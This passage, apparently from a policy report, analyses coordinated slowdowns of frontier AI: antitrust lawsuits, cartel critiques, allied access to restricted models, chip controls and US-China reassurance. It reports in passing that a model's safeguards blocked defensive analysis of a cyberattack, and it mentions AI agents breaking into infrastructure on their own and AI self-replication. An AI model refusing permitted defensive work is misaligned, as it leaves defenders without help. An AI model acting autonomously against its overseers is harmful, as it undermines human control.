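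A shared auditor could also raise antitrust problems, judging by two cases in Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit in which customers accused Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates by giving private data to the same software company and following its recommendations. In 2025 the appeals court that covers California had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas. An auditor that collected private training records from every lab and told each one when to stop would play a role somewhat similar to the software company's, although its purpose would be to limit danger, not to raise prices.

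### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs say the agreement was largely made on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed the essay, and they cite the July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier. They say that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

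The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If the plaintiffs won, companies could still pause alone or wait for a law, but would have much more reason to avoid contracts with one another.

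The case is at an early stage. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). On 16 November, the judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). That ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

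The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, but the executives had endorsed a slower pace without settling what any of them would do. The plaintiffs will also have to show that the agreement harmed them. Legal 500 describes a recent case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers could face the same difficulty, especially since Anthropic and Google kept releasing models that autumn.

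A precise conditional commitment would make both points easier to prove. If three companies each adopted a 60-day wait because the other two had promised the same, the plaintiffs could point to the terms, the date and the length of the delay.

Amodei had expected legal trouble. Huamani reports that Amodei asked the government in his essay to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. Amodei thought this would require a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Such a waiver would let executives discuss a limit with less fear of federal action, but it might not let them adopt one.

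In Lawfare in March, Felstead had suggested a broader step, in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce competition law, would say that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. But federal guidance would not stop a state attorney general from suing, and it would not have stopped the four subscribers either. Protection against those lawsuits would have to come from Congress.

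In a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He is right about much of that work, because a company can admit evaluators, publish test results and announce its own delays without any agreement with a competitor. These steps show competitors how careful the company is now, but they don't commit it to holding back next year.

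### Cartel or mutual assurance?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies financially. They spend enormous sums on training for fear of being overtaken, and they could spend less if everyone slowed down. New safety rules would also burden smaller companies more. If outside evaluation cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on evaluation, while a company with $100 million would spend 10%.

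The article also compares the plan to the cartels that American railways tried to form. The railways lobbied for laws requiring them to publish their rates, so that cartel members could no longer attract customers with secret discounts. Embedded evaluators could similarly expose a lab that secretly kept training. The comparison is apt in this limited respect, because members of cartels and safety agreements alike need to trust one another, and inspection helps them do so.

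In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them. On this view, a company's request for regulation is not evidence that it is sacrificing anything. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

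Amodei had already replied to similar charges in August, when he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Parts of his November plan support this claim. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they obey the regulations. A cartel would more likely ask for protection from both. He also wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, in a passage that thezvi quotes approvingly. Still, a leading company can gain from a rule that hurts it if the rule hurts its competitors more.

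The case for allowing an agreement is that the people harmed without one may not be the labs' customers. Competition law protects customers, on the theory that rivalry gives them better and cheaper products. But an AI agent could attack the computers of a hospital that never bought a subscription from the company that built it. If several labs would each hold back only when confident that the others will, banning them from making promises to one another leaves them racing towards a result that none of them prefers. A law could solve the problem, but in June Felstead saw no sign that one was imminent. Without a law or an agreement, a careful company can only hold back alone, with no assurance that others will do the same.

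The same agreement can be both a safety measure and a cartel, so its terms are a better guide than the motives behind it. Members of a cartel gain by limiting whatever is profitable to limit, and they want every possible competitor to be bound. A safety agreement does not need to restrict cheap models that pose little danger, or slow down a company that is far from building a dangerous one. If a leading developer let its followers catch up, that would therefore be fairly good evidence that it was not trying to form a cartel.

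### Letting followers catch up

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower, and both advance at the same speed. If one unit of ability is a month's progress at today's pace, the leader starts at level 6 and the follower at 0. The table shows where they would be after a year under different limits.

| Limit | Leader | Follower | Follower's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 12 | Six months behind |
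| Everyone stops | 6 | 0 | Unable to catch up |
| Everyone moves at half speed | 12 | 6 | Twelve months behind |
| Half speed only above level 6 | 12 | 9 | Six months behind, but closer in ability |
| Half speed only for companies with high revenue | 12 | 12 | Level, and about to overtake |

When the limit applies only above level 6, the follower moves at full speed for six months and reaches level 6 when the leader is at 9. Both then move at half speed, so the gap stays at 3. The follower gains because customers see two models of more similar ability. The leader loses half its advantage, but the follower can't overtake it if both obey the limit. Public safety suffers because a second developer passes level 6 after six months, rather than the twelve months it would have taken if everyone had slowed down.

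Exempting companies with low revenue would bring back the leader's fear of being overtaken, because a developer with a rich backer and few customers could pass the leader after a year without having to slow down. Revenue is a sensible basis for deciding who should pay for expensive audits, but a limit on the speed of development should depend on what a company's models can do. The tests would also have to be good enough to detect when a follower's models cross the capability threshold.

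Even a limit based on capability makes agreement among the leaders harder. In the example where a developer had to be two-thirds sure that its partner would hold back, joint restraint was worth 4 to that developer. If losing part of its lead to followers lowers that value to 3.5, the developer has to be 80% sure.

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days after a large jump in capability, and its effect on followers would depend on how a law measured the jump. If the law compared a new model with the company's own previous one, a follower might have to wait after reaching a level the leaders had passed months earlier. If it compared the new model with the best model anywhere, only the leaders would wait. Two such waits a year would total four to six months, so an exempt follower could close much of a six-month gap, although the leaders could continue other work during the waits.

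A government could also give trailing developers computing power. If this made a follower 50% faster until it reached level 6, the follower would get there in four months and remain four months behind the leader instead of six. That might persuade a follower to sign, but it would further reduce the leader's advantage.

Smaller developers also want a say in the rules. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to develop industry standards together, but Cohere and Mistral did not sign it. Taking part in those meetings would let smaller developers object to standards that only the largest companies could afford. They might also want to help choose a shared auditor. The American Conservative points out that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

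Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the hardest to exempt. Their developers cannot recall them, and someone else could train a model released just below the threshold until it crossed that threshold. But restricting them could also hinder responses to attacks. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face used an open model, GLM, to analyse the July attack because Claude's safeguards prevented it from using Anthropic's models. One compromise would be to set a lower limit for open-weight models. If the general limit began at level 6, a company could publish the weights of models up to level 5 and keep anything more capable on its own servers.

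## What allied governments fear and what they have been offered

A limit that lets trailing developers catch up would help Canada, which has Cohere, and France, which has Mistral. Most US allies have no company near the frontier. Their banks, laboratories and armies depend on foreign models and chips, so their governments have to worry about American restraint as well as recklessness. A US company may withhold a dangerous model from allies while American organisations go on using it.

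Suppose the leading developers agree to give models that can find software flaws only to vetted organisations in the United States. A bank in Ohio can use one to check its systems, but a bank in Lisbon can't. If criminals get a similar model six months later, the Ohio bank has had six months to prepare. The Lisbon bank will have received the makers' fixes for any software that both banks use, but nobody will have checked the systems it built for itself with such a model.

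Portugal's government would then have both fears that Snyder described. Washington might abandon it by withholding tools it needs, and an agreement among the leaders might trap it under limits it had no part in setting.

### Chips by tier

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that set how many advanced AI chips each country could import from American companies.

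| Tier | Countries | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Second | Most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India | About 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with ways to apply for more |
| Third | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

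Elon Musk's company xAI put about 100,000 such chips into one data centre in 2024. Poland, a NATO member with some 37 million people, could import half that number over three years, or the full number if it signed an agreement with Washington on security.

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier. European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič replied on the day of publication that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". Polish and Swiss officials objected too.

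The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. One reason it gave was the harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in the second tier. The allies' complaints may have helped, but NVIDIA had also campaigned against the rule, and the new president had little attachment to his predecessor's policy. Poland no longer faced a known cap, but the withdrawal did not guarantee chips to any country, and Poland could not be sure what Washington would allow next.

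No evidence shows that the tiers changed what the excluded countries did. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres, but the EU had begun choosing sites for smaller centres in 2024, before the rule existed. South Korea was in the first tier and still started a national programme in 2025 to build its own models.

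At that month's AI summit in Paris, Britain, which was in the first tier, refused to sign the declaration, while Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, all in the second tier, signed it. This is the opposite of what one would expect if resentment had determined who signed.

### Who got Mythos

Anthropic's restricted models are a better test, because allies lost access to something they could have used immediately. In April 2026 the company gave a preview of Mythos to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Politico surveyed eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, according to The Decoder. Only Germany's said it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not tested the model.

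Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had already examined Mythos and published its findings, according to Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil*. The government set up the institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported on 16 April that Anthropic expected to bring the model to British banks within a week.

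Those left out had two main complaints. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have access "to avoid competitive distortions". A spokesman for the Dutch cybersecurity agency said it was hard to verify the impact of the flaws without technical details. The Dutch complaint matters more for a restriction on dangerous capabilities, because a government that can't examine the danger has to take a foreign company's word that the restriction is necessary.

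The Next Web reports that Germany's central bank urged the EU to demand access to Anthropic's Mythos model, while the European Central Bank asked lenders how they were preparing for AI-powered attacks. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that Commission officials planned to visit the company in San Francisco on 28 May. Within days, Anthropic had agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

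On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* gives a secondhand list of 14 countries, including Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

Ten days later the US government overruled the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that barred every foreign national from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, meant for the general public. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and made no exception for Britain, whose institute had just helped to test Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

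Some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to an older preview, but ENISA lost access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). After two weeks, the US government let more than 100 American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (ARY News, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). It lifted most of the remaining controls around the end of June. In return, Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the government on how it releases future models (IO+, *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe*, 2026).

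ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until about 10 September, some 90 days after the order, compared with 14 days for the first American organisations. Washington did not cause all the delay. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* mentions unsettled questions about how much Anthropic would see of the EU's systems while ENISA used the model. By September there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

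### Britain loses its place

Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had also withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain, leaving the British institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. There were reports later that month that OpenAI would withhold a new model too.

The White House had asked the companies to stop sharing unreleased models with the institute. According to Kommersant, it said that the developers were American and the United States should check their systems first. The companies reportedly did not object. Kommersant dates the request to late September, which is too late to explain a decision reported on the 9th, so either the request came earlier or Anthropic had begun withholding models before being asked.

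On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed a ban. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

Britain is one of America's closest allies and had more practice testing these models than any other foreign government. It still lost access for about a month, though nobody had accused it of misusing a model or leaking a secret. In April Amodei had told the Financial Times that his company was keen to share Mythos with allied governments. An ally's access therefore depends on both the company and the White House, which can stop the company from providing it.

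### Complaints or changes?

There is no evidence that an allied government started a national AI project because it had lost access to Mythos, though there were many calls for one. In June the French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned of an American "kill switch" that threatened scientific work, and IO+ describes growing demands for Europe to build its own systems. In October Narayan planned to argue that Britain had to develop more technology itself to have a greater say, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

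Exclusion did not lead to looser rules either. In October, Britain announced tighter rules that would require companies running critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. The EU's proposal to delay parts of its AI law dates from November 2025, five months before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had heard of Mythos.

There is also no sign of governments refusing to sign agreements. In September, while his officials were shut out, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations that he wanted to use Britain's G20 presidency to draw up a single set of global standards.

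The excluded governments lobbied to be let back in, with some success. This resembles Blankenship's finding that an exposed ally with nowhere else to go may work harder to keep its protector. Their response is weak evidence about the general claim, because nobody had asked them to accept a burdensome restriction in return for access. National projects also take longer to start than the few months since June, so some governments may still start one.

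### A warning without the method

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a danger in a way that gave at least one ally more usable information. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret, but said that the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

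The US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, said it concerned algorithms now in use, and saw no immediate threat to the public.

Britain could act on the warning without knowing how the attack works, because the newer standards that protect against it were already public. A government that believes the warning can move its systems to those standards sooner. A warning about Mythos was less useful, because a bank told that a model can find hidden flaws still has to find the flaws in its own systems. Warning allies while withholding how an attack works is therefore most useful when they can defend themselves without those details.

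An ally without a briefing had to trust the word of two companies and Britain, and it could not tell which of its systems to replace first. The price of Bitcoin fell sharply amid speculation about the findings, although the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

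American agencies also had a head start. On 2 December, three days before the companies' announcement, the National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their switch. It is too early to know whether the disclosure will change any ally's policy.

### What the coalition plans offer

Several proposals would replace this case-by-case treatment with membership of a coalition.

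In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for a coalition of democracies that would grow by making membership more attractive than staying out. Members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment, adopt compatible safety rules, and defend one another against hostile uses of AI. They would also have to deny chips to adversaries and reject AI-powered repression.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two arrangements that would affect allies. Under the first, a Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if their regulation of frontier AI met international standards, which an international agency would check. Under the second, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in partnership with companies. Few allies could afford to do this alone by 2030, when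 Belfield expects that a frontier training run could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and follow investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty with a different bargain. Nobody, including the United States, would train more powerful general models. Members would put their advanced chips into monitored centres and could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes. Richer members would help poorer ones with costs and give them technical advice.

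| Plan | What members would get | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Chips, chipmaking equipment and help with defence | Any supplier, above all the United States |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Permission to import advanced chips | Exporting countries, if a member failed to meet the standards |
| Belfield's partnership | A part in a joint frontier project | Chiefly the United States, as its leader |
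| MIRI's treaty | Supervised computing and existing safe applications | A council that starts with the United States and China |

In his list, Amodei does not promise members access to the most capable models, which ENISA and the British institute had been asking for. He also wants every nation to keep full authority over its own affairs. That should reassure a government that fears being trapped, but it would also leave Washington free to repeat the order of 12 June.

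Belfield's chip agreement seems to protect members' supply better, because a member could lose it only for failing a standard that it knew in advance. The June order, by contrast, came in a letter that gave no details of the security concern behind it.

Under MIRI's treaty, unlike the other plans, an ally need not fear falling much further behind the United States, because the United States would have stopped too. But the ally would give up a lot of control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would bar anyone from keeping more computing power together outside a monitored site than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty's technical body could also tighten the limits immediately, for 30 days, unless the council objected.

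Leaving would be even harder. A departing member would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own chip clusters, and if it then raced to build superintelligence, it would face sanctions and perhaps sabotage.

### Which allies could hold the leaders to a promise

Some allies have leverage that would make a promise to them more believable. MIRI points out that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, that Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the AI processors, and that two of the three main suppliers of their memory are South Korean. If Washington cut off the Netherlands, the Dutch government could hold back ASML's machines, whereas Portugal has nothing comparable to withhold.

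Smaller allies could ask for data centres in their own countries. Anthropic is considering Australia as a second place to train its models, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. An Australian site would give Anthropic something to lose if relations broke down, though it would not give the Australian government the right to use those models.

A national project is another form of insurance. Suppose a government can build its own weaker model, worth 2 to it, or rely on the coalition, which is worth 4 while the supply lasts and 0 if it stops. If it joined the coalition and kept a small programme of its own, it would get 3.5 after the programme's cost while the supply lasted, and would still have 1 if the supply stopped.

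With these numbers, a government should stay out if it puts the chance of lasting supply below 40%. Between 40% and 67%, it should join but keep its own programme, and above 67% it should rely on the coalition completely. A national AI project may therefore make it easier for a doubtful ally to join. Belfield's partnership would eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects, so it would need to give its members much stronger guarantees than a looser coalition would.

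### Everyone else

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that Amodei's plan leaves out most of the world. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. Inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, many of which would be outside the coalition. Ryan adds that governments are unlikely to obey rules they had no part in writing. He also objects that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although their hospitals and power grids are often the least protected.

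The restricted release of Mythos followed much the same lines. The 14 countries on the June list included none in Africa or Latin America.

Amodei could answer that his coalition is meant to grow until it includes everyone, and that it's easier to begin with governments that already trust one another. In Ryan's own example of a universal approach, negotiators spent years designing inspections for the treaty that bans biological weapons, and the United States rejected the result in 2001. Ryan concludes that work on verification should start early, but the failure also suggests why an ally might prefer a small coalition now to a universal one that may never begin.

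MIRI rejects a democratic club for another reason. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) takes as its model the alliance against Hitler, in which Britain and the Soviet Union put aside their hostility to defeat a greater threat. MIRI estimates in its draft treaty that a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would hold only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore need many other countries to take part, which gives those countries some bargaining power before they sign.

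But the many members of MIRI's coalition would not have an equal voice. The council would begin with two governments and add others mainly for their power or their influence over AI development. A country such as Kenya could join from the start, which it could not do in Amodei's coalition, but could still have almost no say in what its own data centres were allowed to do.

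## Reassuring partners without alarming rivals

MIRI would put China at the head of its coalition from the start, while Amodei would begin without China. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". The Indian Express reports that, to protect that lead, he wants limits on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, better defences against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). This may reassure an American company that fears being overtaken, but a Chinese official would see from the same plan that the slowdown is meant to leave China in second place.

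Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. One state takes a step to protect itself, another can't tell whether the step is defensive and feels less safe, and its response then seems to confirm the first state's fears. American chip controls may already have had some of this effect. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent remarked that Chinese companies were ordering few of NVIDIA's H200 chips, the best that China may buy under licence, while they tried to develop their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

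The payoffs from the two-developer example show how hard it is to satisfy both sides. Suppose each government, like the developers, values joint restraint at 4 and racing alone at 3, and so must be two-thirds sure that the other will hold back. If Washington keeps its chip controls during the slowdown, joint restraint might be worth only 3 to China, no more than racing alone, and China would have to be certain of Washington's restraint before holding back. If Washington lifts the controls, joint restraint might be worth only 3 to Washington, which would then need the same certainty about China. If a compromise made joint restraint worth 3.5 to each, each would need to be 80% sure of the other's restraint.

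### How much time a lead buys

Chip controls matter to Amodei's plan because they affect how long American developers could slow down alone. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers worked at full speed, China would catch up after 14 months. The Americans would have done seven months' work in that time, so the slowdown would have given them seven extra months.

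If the controls held Chinese developers to three-quarters of their usual speed, those developers would need 28 months to catch up, and the slowdown would add 14 months. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to work on making AI systems safe, and on these figures he would get it only with the controls.

The lead may be smaller than that. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford University report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A smaller lead gives the United States less time to slow down alone and more reason to keep the controls.

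Anthropic defended the controls in an essay about two possible versions of 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief, which underlies much American policy, that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. If coming second is less damaging than that belief implies, protecting the lead matters less. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, pausing likewise becomes easier as the winner's advantage shrinks.

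The two aims also conflict more under some restrictions than others. Amodei ranked possible agreements with China from a ban on narrow, dangerous uses, through joint testing and a speed limit, to a full pause. Neither government needs AI-made biological weapons to keep its position, so a ban on them threatens nobody's lead. Joint testing could expose secrets about how a model works. Like the trailing companies, China would take longer to catch up under a speed limit and could not catch up at all under a full pause. Chip controls would make either of these two restrictions harder for China to accept, because it would also have less computing power when the restriction ended.

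### What the two governments said

In the days after Amodei's essay, senior American politicians gave China as the reason not to slow down. Qi reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted the labs to answer for what they created but also wanted to stay ahead of China. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too.

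President Trump went further on 24 September, the morning he met President Xi Jinping, writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). If he was right about China, neither government was waiting for reassurance about the other.

KIOS reports that a Chinese government spokesperson called the proposal unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned that fear-mongering and confrontation would hinder good international rules for AI. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Qi, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Johnson and Ma each expected the other's country to keep going.

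Qi quotes trade and telecoms specialists but no Chinese developers or AI scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, several Chinese scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in declaring that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Amodei's speed limit addresses much the same danger, but the scientists signed their statement more than two years before he proposed a slowdown, and they did not speak for their government.

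Xi was more conciliatory than the spokespeople. At the White House he said that the two countries could ensure that AI is "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). He also said that they should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other (Hindustan Times, *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*). After the summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Los Angeles Times, *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*).

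These remarks suggest that China objects less to safety measures than to a protected American lead. They don't show that China would slow down if Washington dropped the controls. KIOS notes that hundreds of billions in state-led funds support China's AI industry, and that the government wants the technology in 90% of key industrial sectors by 2030. A government with those plans might refuse to slow down on any terms and use chip controls as an excuse.

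### What the summit produced

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results, with AI seventh. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

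The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its wording on AI, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly the same, except that it uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the governments to use their September talks to discuss a slower pace. The agreed wording on AI doesn't mention a slower pace.

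The channel, which the press calls a hotline, might still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gives the example of AI agents that break into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure on their own. He could not see how either government would assure the other that the attack wasn't deliberate. A government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so a message would be more convincing with evidence, such as the agents' activity records. The two governments would have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call, and their published wording doesn't specify either.

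A hotline avoids the conflict between reassuring partners and reassuring rivals, because it leaves everyone's models and chips where they are. Even Amodei, who wants to keep the chip controls, applauded it in his November essay. But it addresses only the fear of a surprise attack and would not ease China's worry about staying behind.

Cooperation and competition both continued in November. On the 10th Bessent said he expected the governments to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the hotline was working yet. On the 16th the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing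 power.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that week and, according to Bessent, agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. They agreed even though Washington had tightened the controls just before the meeting. Their understanding is the kind of narrow ban that Amodei thought most feasible, and neither side lost its place in the race by accepting it. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how it would work.

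### Promising not to exploit a lead

China might fear an American lead less if it believed that Washington would not use the lead against it. Washington could then keep the lead that reassures its partners. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make a promise not to use its lead against China believable.

Patell and Guest consider the possibility of AI so powerful that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way indefinitely by every means of power. They stress that such an advantage may not be possible. But a government that feared it enough might start a war to prevent it. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean choosing not to threaten other countries' survival even with such an advantage, so a country could practise restraint without slowing its AI development.

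| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may stop caring about its reputation |
| Sunk costs | Spending resources now to show good faith | An aggressive state would gladly pay too |
| Instalment costs | Accepting an expense that continues whatever happens | An aggressive state would gladly pay too |
| Reducible costs | Depositing assets that the state loses if it breaks its promise | The deposit may be tiny compared with the gains from dominance |
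| Foreclosure guarantees | Building AI that can't or won't help attack other countries | Nobody can yet build such systems reliably or prove that they work |

Spending money to show good faith fails because an aggressive state has more to gain from looking peaceful. Suppose avoiding a war is worth 3 to a United States that would never exploit its advantage, and 10 to one that is waiting to do so. The second would pay any price the first would. In Kydd's model, by contrast, a gesture reassures because an untrustworthy state is less willing to make it.

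Two problems affect most of these methods. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would hurt the United States today might matter little once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions can change. A future president may want something different, and so may the current one once dominance is within reach. Regular diplomacy helps a little with the second problem because it gives other governments fresh evidence of US intentions.

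Foreclosure guarantees would avoid both problems if they worked, because the United States could no longer exploit its advantage. But China would have to believe that the AI systems it knew about were harmless and that no secret ones existed. A harmless system might still help to invent a weapon that worked without it, or to build a successor with no such limits. Extending the guarantee to later generations of models would require a way to make their behaviour permanent, and somebody could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

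Patell and Guest think these methods would probably not completely reassure a rival that believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. They are more hopeful when the rival is unsure. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 50% chance that Washington would then threaten China's survival. The total danger is 12.5%, and assurances that halved the third probability would lower it to about 6%. If China were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the same assurances would leave the danger at 25%.

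Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing may therefore treat a chief executive's call for a protected lead as government policy, even when the White House rejects his advice on slowing down.

The promise would also leave much of China's complaint unanswered. China could believe that Washington will never threaten its survival and still object to chip controls that keep its companies behind. Chinese officials responding to Amodei talked mostly about fairness and competition. To answer them, Washington would have to promise not to attack and also offer China something it wants, such as chips.

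### Fear of how the agreement ends

Before they join an agreement, governments will also ask how it ends. Finke writes that some people see the lack of consensus on this as an obstacle to reaching any agreement. He looked at eight past arrangements, including treaties on nuclear weapons, warships and the climate. None defined when it would have achieved its purpose and could end. Most only explained how a dissatisfied member could leave.

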